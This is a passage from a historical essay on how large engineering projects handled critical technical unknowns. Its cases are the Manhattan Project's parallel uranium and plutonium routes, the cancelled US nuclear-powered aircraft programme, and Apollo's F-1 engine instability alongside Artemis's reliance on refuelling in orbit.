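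Groves's policy was that if one method was good and another was promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money. James Conant, a senior scientific adviser to the project, had made a similar argument in the spring of 1942, when five ways of producing bomb material looked equally good. Conant wrote that anyone who dropped a few of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

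The project therefore had parallel routes at several levels. Plutonium was a backup for uranium-235, and implosion was a backup for the gun. To enrich uranium, the Army built Y-12 alongside K-25. Y-12 used large magnets, which bend the path of lighter atoms more sharply than that of heavier ones. It had no pilot plant either, and this caused problems. In late 1943 its vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and dirty oil shorted the magnet coils. Groves shut down the first unit on 15 December. By the end of February 1944 the second unit had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 per cent, far less than a weapon needed.

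Lenfle, who studies how organisations manage innovation, uses this history to correct an older theory. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, took the bomb project as a model for pursuing several approaches at once. In their theory, managers back a number of options, wait for better information and then pick the best one. Lenfle thinks this describes the Manhattan Project only until the middle of 1944, and that by then none of the options was working. The project didn't have enough uranium for its gun design, and it had no design that could use the plutonium it would soon receive.

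Groves and Oppenheimer escaped this predicament in ways that the theory had left out. They moved people from the gun design to the implosion design. They brought back thermal diffusion, an enrichment method that the project's advisers had rejected in 1942 as too slow. They also connected the enrichment plants, which they had been treating as competitors.

Philip Abelson, a physicist, had kept working on thermal diffusion for the Navy. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer suggested that its product, though only slightly enriched, could feed the other plants. Groves ordered a full-size version, S-50, on 21 June, and its first unit was ready 69 days after construction began. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.71 to 0.89 per cent. This was useless for a bomb, but it gave the next plant a quarter more uranium-235 in every kilogram of feed. From late April 1945 the uranium went through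 S-50, then K-25, then Y-12.

This worked because all three plants handled the same substance and differed only in how far they enriched it. Lenfle notes that the uranium and plutonium routes could not be joined in this way, so the project had to pursue both to the end and hope that at least one succeeded.

Lenfle describes the project as a case of unforeseeable uncertainty, in which managers cannot list beforehand what might go wrong. That seems slightly too strong for the three episodes here. Everyone knew about the barrier, Seaborg had warned about plutonium-240, and Wheeler had warned about neutron-absorbing fission products. But nobody could tell which of the many worries would matter, or how much. Parallel routes and spare capacity are useful here too, since neither requires a correct guess.

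Lenfle also concludes that parallel routes greatly improve the odds of success, but we can't tell by how much from one famous success. Extra routes add less protection when they can fail for the same reason, and in the summer of 1944 all the routes were in trouble at once, partly because the project had rushed them all.

Other urgent weapons projects have succeeded with a different approach. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, compare the bomb with Polaris, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process rather than exploring several solutions at once. Many professionals would be more comfortable with the Polaris approach. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper that Lenfle co-wrote, in which experienced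 project managers react with distaste when they hear how the Manhattan Project worked. The project broke the rule of finishing one phase before paying for the next, a rule close to what GAO now asks of federal agencies.

### What the routes cost

By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, and K-25 alone cost about as much as five months of spending at that rate. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets at Y-12. By the end of the war, the Oak Ridge works were using a seventh of all the electricity generated in the country.

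Little of this was pure waste. All three enrichment plants contributed to the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, and plutonium from Hanford was used in the desert test and the Nagasaki bomb. The clearest losses were the first version of the Decatur factory and the work on the plutonium gun, which included a programme to purify plutonium to the very high standard the gun required.

Some of the plants ran only briefly, however. S-50 closed in September 1945, a year after its first unit was ready. Y-12 stopped separating uranium in December 1946, the month K-25 first produced weapons-grade material. Gaseous diffusion, which in 1944 had looked like the most expensive mistake of the three, continued at Oak Ridge until 1985.

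Even the Manhattan Project did not pursue every method, and one it rejected later proved good. Its leaders gave up on the gas centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it, because of several technical problems. Oak Ridge engineers ran centrifuges successfully in the early 1960s, and in 1977 President Carter announced that the next American enrichment plant would use them. It is hard to say whether more money could have made centrifuges work by 1945, but Conant's warning about the slower horse applied to this decision too.

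### Money, secrecy and the German deadline

Few other projects could do this. Roosevelt's support gave Groves almost unlimited funds, the help of much of American industry and a staff with several Nobel laureates. When he needed land at Oak Ridge, some 3,000 residents had to leave within weeks. If the project's success depended on these advantages, people with ordinary resources can learn little from it.

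Lenfle answers that the money made it easier to pursue many routes on a huge scale, but that not knowing which route will work is a common problem, and pursuing several in parallel is one general way to deal with it. This is partly convincing, since looking again at a rejected idea costs little, as does moving staff from a nearly finished design to one that is in trouble. Spare channels in a reactor are also much cheaper than a spare reactor.

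But the rescue of 1944 depended on having several very expensive plants at once. With money for only one enrichment plant, the leaders would have had to choose in 1942, when the committee reviewing the options ranked gaseous diffusion first. On its actual schedule, K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, could not have produced weapons-grade uranium by itself until December 1946. A project with less money might therefore have made a sensible choice and still had no uranium bomb during the war.

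Secrecy matters less to the objection because it often hindered the project. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the project, and Groves was not up to date on Abelson's work until Oppenheimer wrote to him about it. The purchasing system that concealed Los Alamos also caused long delays. But secrecy did spare Groves from publicly explaining why the Army was constructing one of the largest buildings in the world before it had the part the building needed to work.

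The project was rushed because the Allies feared a German bomb, but it had no weapon ready when Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before the desert test. Gosling (1999) writes in *The Manhattan Project* that the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at its beginning, although the Allies feared one until an intelligence mission in 1944. The fear was reasonable in 1942, when Roosevelt and his advisers had no means of checking it. By August 1944 Groves and Marshall recognised that Germany might surrender before a bomb was ready and that Japan would then be the likely target. By then the factories were standing or well advanced, and work continued.

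The project solved its critical subproblems too late for the war with Germany, but in time for the date Groves had given Marshall. American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and the plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later, killing tens of thousands of people in each city.

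## The nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946 to 1961

Between 1946 and 1961 the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear research, spent about $1.04 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. When President John F. Kennedy cancelled the Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion programme, no aircraft had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype. Most of the figures here come from GAO's 1963 audit, *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*.

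The attraction of nuclear power was range. A reactor uses so little fuel that a nuclear aircraft could in principle stay in the air for days. In 1955 the Air Force asked for a bomber that could take off from deep inside the United States, fly a roundabout route to a target anywhere in the world and return to the same base.

In 1947 the Air Force thought it could demonstrate nuclear flight in five years. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024), Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists felt that this schedule bordered on lunacy, and wanted research on high-temperature materials to come first. Experts who met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1948 to settle the matter thought some version of nuclear flight was probably achievable, but would take 15 years and at least a billion dollars. They warned that guided missiles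 might by then have made the bomber obsolete, and that a crash would leave the site uninhabitable. The Air Force quoted their view that nuclear flight was probably achievable, while its opponents quoted their estimates and warnings.

The United States committed to the project in 1951, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff declared a military need for an aircraft reactor and the government signed contracts with engine and airframe companies. The critical subproblem was to make a reactor hot enough to drive a jet engine and light enough to fly with its shielding.

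### Heat, weight and the crew's dose

A jet engine compresses air, heats it and expels it backwards. In a nuclear aircraft the reactor does the heating, and the thrust from each pound of air depends mainly on how hot the air gets. Fraas and Savolainen (1954), in *ORNL Aircraft Nuclear Power Plant Designs*, calculated that the air had to enter the turbine at 1,140°F (about 615°C) or more. They also wanted each cubic centimetre of the reactor core to produce at least 1 kilowatt of heat, the output of a small electric heater, and preferably 5.

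The core had to be this compact because of the shield. If the core is a sphere of radius *r* and the shield around it has thickness *t*, then

shield weight ∝ (*r* + *t*)³ − *r*³

Suppose a spherical core needs a shield three feet thick. The shield's weight is proportional to the cube of its outer radius minus the cube of the core's radius, which is 4³ − 1³ = 63 for a one-foot core radius and 5³ − 2³ = 117 for a two-foot radius. The larger core needs nearly twice the weight of shielding, but the smaller one has only an eighth of the volume, so it must produce eight times as much heat per cubic foot for the same power. Designers could therefore save weight only by making the reactor harder to cool.

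Designers could also save weight by shielding the reactor only partly and putting the rest of the shielding around the crew. *Details on the NX2*, a magazine article from the period, quotes Andrew Kalitinsky, who led nuclear work at the aircraft maker Convair, as saying that a completely shielded reactor would make the aircraft much heavier for the same thrust. Distance from the reactor also helped, because doubling it cuts the dose to roughly a quarter. The crew of Convair's planned NX-2 would have sat 100 feet forward of the engines, according to What is Nuclear's *The Story of the Atomic Airplane*.

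Even so, each cubic foot of cabin needed between 50 and 500 pounds of shielding. If the five crew members had 100 cubic feet each, the cabin shield would weigh between 25,000 and 250,000 pounds. Engineers in Idaho expected the whole aircraft to weigh at least 600,000 pounds, and the cabin shield could be 4 to 42 per cent of that figure. A divided shield also left strong radiation outside the cabin, which made rubber lose its elasticity, turned lubricants gummy and made the aircraft unsafe for ground crews to approach.

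A full shield around the reactor avoids most of these problems, but it is practical only on a very large aircraft. Engineers later worked out designs that would limit the crew's dose to 2.5 rem in 1,000 hours of flight, half of what American rules now allow a radiation worker in a year. In these designs, a 500,000-pound aircraft could carry a payload of 25,000 pounds, or 5 per cent of its weight, while a million-pound aircraft could carry 190,000 pounds, or 19 per cent. The share rose because the shield did not have to grow in proportion to the aircraft. The calculations did not include the danger of a crash.

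The AEC's safety staff in Idaho did study crashes. In 1957 they hung a used nuclear fuel element over a pool of burning jet fuel for two hours, and it stayed essentially intact. They then melted nuclear fuel in a furnace, which took 90 seconds. The wind shifted and carried the resulting radioactive cloud back over another part of the site, but by then the cloud was barely detectable.

### Two ways to heat the air

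The programme pursued two approaches in parallel. General Electric developed the direct cycle, in which air passed from the compressor through the reactor, where the fuel elements heated it, and then through the turbine and out of the nozzle. This was mechanically simple, but the fuel elements needed a large surface to heat the air, which made the reactor and its shield large and heavy. The exhaust was also radioactive.

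In Pratt & Whitney's indirect cycle, liquid metal carried heat out of the reactor to a second loop of liquid metal, which heated the air through radiators in the engine. Liquid metal carries heat so well that the core could be smaller and the shield lighter. But the engineers had to find alloys that could hold very hot liquid metal, and pumps and radiators light enough to fly. The government spent $468 million on operating costs for the direct cycle and $209 million for the indirect cycle.

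The indirect cycle went through three reactor designs. Pratt & Whitney began with water at very high pressure, then switched in 1954 to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory design that circulated uranium dissolved in molten fluoride salt through the reactor. Oak Ridge ran a small version, the Aircraft Reactor Experiment, for several days that November. GAO describes it as the first known reactor to produce power at the temperatures a jet engine needs. The AEC cancelled a well-advanced 60-megawatt successor in October 1957 because there was money for only one indirect design and a solid-fuelled reactor looked more promising for supersonic flight.

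In November 1959 the AEC compared the two routes and still could not choose between them. General Electric was ahead in engineering but had the weight problem. Pratt & Whitney's design was lighter, but the company had never built or operated a reactor, and nobody had used its coolant, lithium, in one.

### Engines on rails and a reactor in the air

General Electric tested its reactors in the Idaho desert. The first assembly of reactor and jet engine weighed 80 tons, and a shielded locomotive pulled it a mile and a half along a four-rail track to the test pad. According to Idaho National Laboratory, on 30 December 1955 operators started the engine on ordinary fuel, raised the reactor's power and let the fuel valve close. The engine kept running on nuclear heat alone, which no aircraft engine had done before. But the reactor gave off more gamma radiation than expected, so the aircraft might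 need a heavier shield.

The engineers then cut a hole in the middle of the reactor and tested materials there at up to 2,800°F, which led them to move from metals towards ceramics. A third reactor, which ran until the end of 1960, lay horizontally as it would in an aircraft and had a flight-type shield. It drove two engines and eventually started them without chemical fuel. Between tests, the crew filled a gap in the reactor's walls with mercury to shield them while they worked nearby.

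These tests showed that a reactor could run a jet engine, but they could not show whether a reactor light enough to fly would run for long at the necessary temperature. General Electric's engine for the NX-2 had run only on chemical fuel by the end of 1960, and its first nuclear test was due in 1962.

Meanwhile, the Air Force did fly a small air-cooled reactor, inside a B-36 bomber that Convair had modified and renamed the NB-36H. The aircraft made 47 flights between September 1955 and March 1957. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025), it spent 215 hours in the air, with the reactor running for 89 of them. Ordinary engines drove the aircraft, and the reactor powered nothing on board. The flights were a fairly representative test of how a divided shield protected a crew and how radiation affected equipment, but they did not test nuclear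 propulsion, which was the harder problem.

### Eight goals in nine years

GAO's auditors counted eight changes of emphasis after April 1952:

| Period | Goal | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 1952 to May 1953 | Fly a test aircraft on nuclear power in late 1956 | The National Security Council decided that national security did not require the programme |
| May 1953 to Nov 1954 | Research on reactors and components | The Air Force declared an urgent need for a bomber |
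| Nov 1954 to Dec 1956 | A bomber capable of a supersonic dash, in service in 1963 | Predicted weight was too high and the dash too short |
| Jan to Mar 1957 | Develop reactors, with no plan to fly | A congressional subcommittee asked for a definite goal |
| Apr 1957 to Feb 1958 | First flight in 1963 or 1964 | President Eisenhower rejected a rush to fly early |
| Mar to Oct 1958 | A useful subsonic military aircraft | The Air Force chose a specific mission |
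| Oct 1958 to Jul 1959 | An aircraft that would stay aloft carrying missiles | The Pentagon refused to pay for a flight programme |
| Jul 1959 to Mar 1961 | Better reactors, then a flight in the mid-1960s | Kennedy cancelled the programme |

The expected date of the first flight kept moving back. In 1947 it was five years away. In 1956 officials expected the flight in about 1960, and in 1960, after 13 years of work, the plan was for mid-1965, still five years away.

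The Air Force's slogan was "Fly early!", and pressure to do so grew after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. That month a congressional subcommittee appealed to Eisenhower for more support and target dates. He replied that any dates would be somewhat arbitrary, because the aircraft needed materials beyond existing knowledge.

At public hearings in July 1959, supporters of an early flight argued that aviation had always advanced in steps and that first prototypes always performed poorly. The AEC's scientific advisers thought General Electric's engine could already fly an experimental aircraft, and better fuel elements could go into the same basic system later. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, disagreed. He thought an engine made from available materials could be improved little, if at all, and building one would take effort away from the advanced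 reactors. He complained that most of the $900 million spent so far had gone to shortcuts to early flight, and that the result was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly". Charles Wilson, an earlier Secretary of Defense, also thought it would be a poor aircraft even if everything worked.

I think York had the stronger argument, because by the time of the 1956 cancellation the available materials had already made the planned bomber too heavy.

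Some of the money went on buildings for an aircraft that did not exist. In Idaho the AEC finished an $8 million hangar in July 1959, seven months after its commissioners decided that no nuclear aircraft would fly from the site. A planned runway more than four miles long was never built. GAO found about $17 million worth of facilities that the programme had barely or never used.

### Kennedy's decision

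Kennedy (1961) gave his reasons for ending development in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* on 28 March. After nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, he wrote, the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". Ending development would save $35 million in the coming year's defence budget and at least another $1 billion needed to achieve a first experimental flight.

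General Electric disputed both the prospects and the figure, as the L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011) recounts from a newspaper of that week. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from manufacturers, who had an obvious interest because they and other contractors had more than 7,000 people working on the programme.

By then the bomber was also losing its purpose. The Air Force had begun work on ballistic missiles in about 1946, the same year as the nuclear aircraft, and the missiles were ready first. In the same message Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris submarines, which could carry missiles and stay hidden under the sea for long periods, and for twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a land-based missile. He also cut back the B-70, a conventionally fuelled bomber meant to fly at three times the speed of sound. He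 argued that by the time it entered service, the country would have many missiles that were cheaper and harder to destroy.

The B-70, whose engines did not depend on a comparable unsolved problem, still lost its planned role. York had estimated in 1959 that a nuclear aircraft could not do important military work before about 1970, so even a reactor that met every target would probably have arrived too late to matter. Great endurance still had some military value, since Kennedy wanted the capacity to keep an eighth of the heavy bombers in the air at any time, but existing bombers could do that by refuelling in flight. The nuclear aircraft programme ended with its critical subproblem unsolved, and by then missiles had removed most of the reason to solve it.

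Aviation Week (1963) took the GAO audit to mean that constant reviews and reorientations had doomed the programme. GAO had written only that work this complex could not reach its goal efficiently without some stability, and it did not judge whether the individual changes were reasonable. The Air Force replied that the goal had moved because estimates of what was technically possible kept changing. This is at least partly right, since the supersonic bomber was dropped because of the limits of its materials. Steadier management would have saved money on hangars and abandoned designs, but it would not by itself have produced a lighter shield.

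### What survived

Kennedy kept the research on high-temperature materials and high-performance reactors and moved it to the AEC. The research received about $20 million the following year, two-thirds of it for Pratt & Whitney's lithium-cooled reactor. The AEC said that the materials and shielding work had been of great value to the space programme, though it admitted that nobody could calculate how much time or money this had saved. It assigned the empty hangar to a project on reactors for spacecraft.

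Oak Ridge kept working on molten salt. Its engineers had learned from the aircraft work how to handle liquid fuel at high temperatures, and they built a larger, ground-based molten-salt reactor that ran from 1965 to 1969. Most civilian power reactors used water as their coolant instead, but the molten-salt designs that engineers are still developing began with the Aircraft Reactor Experiment.

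## Moon landings: Apollo's main engine and today's refuelling in orbit

On 25 May 1961, two months after he ended the nuclear aircraft programme, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. Only one American, Alan Shepard, had flown in space, and his flight had lasted 15 minutes. NASA, the American space agency, had not decided how to make the trip to the Moon and had no rocket large enough for it.

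### Choosing a route

NASA's engineers considered three ways to reach the Moon. An enormous new rocket called Nova could launch a single spacecraft that would land on the Moon whole and fly home. Two smaller Saturn rockets could instead meet in Earth orbit, where in one version of the plan the second would pump liquid oxygen into the first. The third option was lunar orbit rendezvous, in which the ship for the journey home would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back up to it.

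The attraction of lunar orbit rendezvous was weight. The rocket equation gives the mass a spacecraft must start with:

starting mass = final mass × *e*^(Δ*v* / *u*)

where Δ*v* is the total change of speed and *u* is the speed of the exhaust. Going down from lunar orbit and back up again takes about 4 kilometres a second, and the exhaust of the lander's engines would travel at about 3. Each tonne that made the round trip therefore needed about 2.8 tonnes of propellant. The capsule that would carry the crew back through the Earth's atmosphere weighed more than 5 tonnes, so leaving it in orbit saved at least 14 tonnes, which is close to the weight of the entire lander.

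The drawback was that two spacecraft would have to meet and dock a quarter of a million miles from any help, and nobody had done this even in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, spent much of 1961 pressing the idea on sceptical superiors. Wernher von Braun, whose team was designing the Saturn rockets and had favoured a meeting in Earth orbit, accepted it in June 1962. NASA announced the choice on 11 July, almost 14 months after Kennedy's speech, and the president's science adviser still thought it was a mistake. Astronauts first docked two spacecraft in March 1966.

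### An engine with no substitute

NASA needed the F-1 whichever route it chose. Rocketdyne had been developing this rocket engine since the 1950s, beginning with an Air Force study of how big a rocket engine could be. The engineers picked the largest thrust anyone could imagine, a million pounds, and NASA later raised the figure to 1.5 million. Five F-1s would lift the Saturn V, NASA's Moon rocket. McCutcheon (2021), in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, writes that there was no "plan B" for reaching the Moon without the F-1.

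NASA knew before Kennedy spoke that the F-1 engine had a serious fault. Rocketdyne ran 44 full-scale tests between January 1959 and May 1960, and in 20 of them the combustion became violently unstable without any outside trigger (Oefelein and Yang, 1993, *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*). Each time, the instability burned the face of the injector, the metal plate that sprays propellant into the combustion chamber. Rocketdyne had cured the same fault in an earlier engine, the E-1, which gave some reason for optimism, but the E-1 had produced less than a third of the F-1's thrust.

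The F-1, the engine for the first stage of the journey to the Moon, first ran at its rated thrust for the full duration on 26 May 1962. On 28 June, while NASA was settling its route, both fuel lines blew off the engine during another test, and it burned up in its own oxygen. Ten more such episodes followed, and two of them destroyed the engine completely.

### How pressure waves destroy an engine

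Each F-1 engine burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. The injector was a metre across, with rings of small holes that aimed jets of propellant at each other. The jets collided and broke into drops, which evaporated, mixed and burned at a pressure of 1,125 pounds per square inch. When Rocketdyne began the design, the highest pressure anyone had achieved was 520.

Burning on this scale is noisy, and some of the noise takes the form of pressure waves that travel round the chamber. Most die out. But a wave also disturbs the spray as it passes, breaking up drops and mixing them faster, so the propellant burns faster there for a moment and releases extra heat. If the extra heat arrives while the pressure is high, it pushes the pressure higher still. The stronger wave disturbs the spray more, which releases more heat, and so on. The physicist Lord Rayleigh had worked out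 the general condition in 1878. Over one cycle, a wave gains energy in proportion to

∫ *p*′ *q*′ d*t*

where *p*′ is the amount by which the pressure differs from its average at each moment and *q*′ is the same for the rate of heating. A wave grows if it gains more energy this way than it loses to friction and through the nozzle.

In the F-1, the usual pressure wave spun around the chamber about 500 times a second. With one of the injectors, the pressure swings reached about 400 per cent of the average pressure. Such waves strip away the thin layer of cooler gas that protects the metal, and the flame then burns through the metal.

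Engineers could not use Rayleigh's condition to predict whether a given injector would be safe. At 500 cycles a second, one cycle takes two milliseconds, so if the drops burn one millisecond later, heat that was strengthening the wave will weaken it. To calculate when the drops would burn, engineers would have needed to know how the jets broke up, how large the drops were, how fast they evaporated and how the turbulent gas mixed, all while the wave was changing each of these. Oefelein and Yang write that basic research on the subject was in its infancy in the 1950s. Results from small engines were also an uncertain guide to large ones, because waves have a different frequency in a narrower chamber.

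### Setting off charges in a running engine

NASA set up a committee of specialists in July 1962, and in October it began Project First, an all-out effort to make the engine stable. The project ran until September 1966 and included about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development. Engineers tried 14 basic patterns of injector holes and 15 layouts of baffles, which are metal fins that stick out from the injector and obstruct sideways waves.

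The engineers first needed a way to tell whether a change had worked. Spontaneous instability was unpredictable, so a few stable runs proved little. At low thrust it had appeared in about a tenth of runs, and a new injector that was no better would still get through 20 runs in a row without instability 12 per cent of the time. So the engineers created the disturbance themselves. They mounted a charge of 13.5 grains of explosive powder (less than a gram) in the side of the chamber and set it off within a second of the engine reaching full power. The blast roughly doubled the pressure for an instant, and they timed how long the disturbance took to die away.

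Engineers on Project First began by testing three injectors, and none recovered from an instability until someone cut off the propellant. In one, which had a flat face, pressure swings reached 150 per cent of the average pressure. A similar injector with baffles limited the swings to about 65 per cent, which made them less likely to wreck the engine. However, the baffled injector became unstable spontaneously more often.

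The first real progress came from enlarging the fuel holes. At the same total flow, the fuel came out more slowly and in larger drops. These took longer to evaporate, so they burned further from the injector, where the waves affected combustion less.

| Injector with baffles | Fuel holes | Fuel speed | Average time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of Project First | 4.0 mm | 46 m/s | Did not recover |
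| First enlargement | 7.1 mm | 16 m/s | 420 milliseconds |
| Second enlargement | 8.9 mm | 11 m/s | 200 milliseconds |
| Design chosen in June 1963 | 5.8 mm | 23 m/s | 108 milliseconds |

Recovery times varied widely around the averages. After the first enlargement, they varied by 368 milliseconds either way, and sometimes a disturbance that had almost died out flared up again. It was also unclear at first whether the larger holes or the slower fuel had helped. When the engineers enlarged the holes on an injector without baffles, it showed no tendency to recover.

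Making the engine more stable could also make it less efficient. In 25 tests, a sloping ring around the edge of the injector quelled every disturbance in less than 20 milliseconds. But it cut the engine's specific impulse, the thrust from each pound of propellant burned per second, to 239 seconds, below the required 260 or so. NASA could have had a stable engine early if it had accepted a much weaker rocket.

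The design chosen in June 1963 ran for a total of 11,040 seconds, about three hours, without going unstable by itself. But it did not recover reliably when the engineers set off their charges, so they kept working for three more years. By the end, the injector damped the disturbance within 45 milliseconds, according to McCutcheon. NASA qualified the F-1 to carry people in September 1966.

The engineers had some guidance for their trial and error. Experiments at Princeton had suggested moving the burning away from the injector, and a see-through test chamber gave them some view of what the flame was doing. They also narrowed the search early, using about two-thirds of the tests on a single combination of holes and baffles and only one or two on each of several others. But they had no theory that could predict which design would work, and in 1993 Oefelein and Yang still thought that results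 from full-scale tests were the best source of information for designers.

The engine's oxygen pump also failed explosively four times, each time after about 110 seconds of running. In November 1963 a pump failed without catching fire, and the engineers found that a blade had broken off inside it. They strengthened the blades. They never explained why the failures came at about 110 seconds and attributed the timing to coincidence, though McCutcheon writes that people who knew the engine still winced when a flight reached that mark.

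### The flight record

Sixty-five F-1s flew, on 12 Apollo launches and the launch of the Skylab space station, and all of them worked. The thousands of ground tests are better evidence of the engine's reliability than these flights. If each engine had a 4.5 per cent chance of failing, all 65 would still work about one time in 20, so the flights alone don't prove that the engine was extremely reliable.

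Even so, the ground tests missed a vibration problem that appeared on the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968. The rocket shook lengthwise for about half a minute as its engines and propellant lines made each other vibrate. A test stand holds a rocket still, so it could not have reproduced this. Engineers added helium to the oxygen lines as a shock absorber, and the next Saturn V carried three men around the Moon.

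### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 smaller engines in its first stage. Its designers avoided the difficulty of a very large combustion chamber, but they had to make 30 engines work side by side. NASA's contractors fired each F-1 alone and then all five together on the finished stage for 125 seconds. The Soviet programme, which was short of money and had started late, never built a test stand for the N1's first stage. The early engines could not be reused after firing, so engineers fired a sample from each batch and installed the rest.

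The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and the first stage failed every time. On the first flight, a fire broke out in the tail and the control system shut down all the engines. In July 1969, less than three weeks before the American landing, the second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The third rolled out of control, and the fourth broke up shortly before its first stage was due to finish burning. The government stopped the programme in 1974. A full test firing would probably have exposed the causes of some of these failures, though perhaps not the roll, which was caused by 30 exhaust jets interacting in flight.

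### The Apollo 1 fire

Apollo's worst accident was a cabin fire, unrelated to the engine, that killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee on 27 January 1967. They were rehearsing a countdown in their capsule on top of the rocket, which had no propellant on board, so NASA did not class the exercise as hazardous. But the cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. The fire probably started from a fault in the wiring. The hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut.

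NASA had flown earlier astronauts in pure oxygen without a fire and had not recognised the rehearsal as dangerous. After the fire, it stopped crewed flights for more than 20 months. Engineers redesigned the hatch to open outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and replaced the pure oxygen used on the launch pad with an oxygen-nitrogen mixture. The halt probably delayed the landing by less than its full length, because the lunar lander was also late. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline.

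### Betting on refuelling in orbit

In April 2021 NASA again committed to a Moon landing that depended on something nobody had done, this time refuelling a giant rocket in orbit. For Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon, it chose a lander based on Starship, the rocket that Elon Musk's company SpaceX was developing mainly for trips to Mars. Starship uses most of its propellant to reach orbit, so it has to refuel there before going on to the Moon. The Earth-orbit plan that NASA passed over in 1962 also involved refuelling, but on a far smaller scale.

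Money had a lot to do with the choice. According to The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an essay critical of the decision, NASA asked Congress for $3.4 billion for landers that year and received $850 million. The agency would normally have paid two companies at this stage but could afford only one. SpaceX offered the lowest price, $2.9 billion, and the greatest capacity, and was paying most of Starship's development costs itself.

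NASA originally planned to avoid much new technology in the lander, but GAO noted in July 2026 that the proposals NASA received relied on fairly immature technologies. GAO has for years advised NASA against going ahead with such technologies.

### Why it is hard to pump cold liquids in space

Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants in orbit since 1978, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). Starship's propellants, oxygen and methane, are harder to handle because they are cryogenic, meaning they are liquid only when very cold. At normal pressure, oxygen boils at −183°C and methane at −162°C. In orbit, heat from the Sun and the Earth warms the tanks, so some of the liquid is always turning into gas, which the ground crew must vent or cool again.

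Weightlessness makes refuelling harder. On Earth, liquid sits over the drain at the bottom of a tank, but in orbit it drifts about in blobs mixed with gas, and a pump that draws in gas stops working properly. Two docked ships can settle the liquid at one end of the tank by firing small thrusters, but they must keep firing them throughout the transfer. The pipes also start out warm, so the first liquid through them flashes into vapour. The coupling between the ships has to seal at temperatures that make many materials shrink and turn brittle.

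In NASA's (2026) report on tests of one such coupling, an engineer called transferring cryogenic propellants between two spacecraft "one of the toughest engineering challenges in spaceflight". SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside a single Starship. This was a useful test of pumping in weightlessness, but it did not involve docking or a coupling.

### How many tankers?

SpaceX plans to launch a depot, fill it with a series of tanker flights, and then send up the lander to refuel from it. The number of tankers depends heavily on how much propellant boils away while the depot waits. If each tanker delivers *p* tonnes and the depot loses *L* tonnes between one delivery and the next, then after *n* flights it holds

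*np* − (*n* − 1)*L*

Suppose, for illustration, that the lander needs 1,200 tonnes and each tanker brings 100. With no losses, 12 flights are enough. If tankers arrive every eight days and the depot loses 1 tonne a day, filling the lander takes 13 flights. If the depot loses 4 tonnes a day, it takes 18. At that rate of loss, if launches slip to one every 25 days, the depot loses each delivery before the next arrives and never fills.

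This helps to explain why the estimates vary so much. *SpaceX Starship timeline delays astronaut moon landing for NASA's Artemis 3 mission* gives an earlier SpaceX figure of up to 12 refuellings. A SpaceX vice president put the number at "10-ish" in 2024, while NASA officials have spoken of a number in the high teens. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives the March 2026 estimate as 10 to 20 tanker flights. NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, counted at least 15 launches, eight days apart, in a report described in Gizmodo's *NASA’s Moon Plan Depends on 15 Starship Launches*. The inspector general also warned that the Kennedy Space Center in Florida was not ready for that launch rate.

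The estimates have not settled since. In November, *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reported that the number of launches was still unknown and that the refuelling would now take place in two separate orbits. A day later, *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* (Werner, 2026) gave a figure of 22 refuellings. More than five years after NASA chose the lander, nobody outside SpaceX can say with confidence how many launches one trip will take.

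### Where the tests and the schedule stand

When NASA chose Starship, its official target for the landing was 2024. The target is now 2028. In 2025 SpaceX lost three Starships in flight tests and a fourth on the ground. By mid-2026, according to GAO, it was more than a year behind its original schedule for the propellant transfer test and for an uncrewed landing. GAO listed propellant transfer among the programme's top risks. The inspector general had reported in March that NASA feared some of the cryogenic technology "will not be adequately mature" in time, as quoted by Cyprus Mail (2026).

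In February 2026 NASA had already changed Artemis III from the first landing into a rehearsal in Earth orbit, where astronauts will practise docking with one or both of the landers now in development. The first landing moved to Artemis IV, in 2028, and NASA may attempt a second that year. In October officials said that Artemis III was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026).

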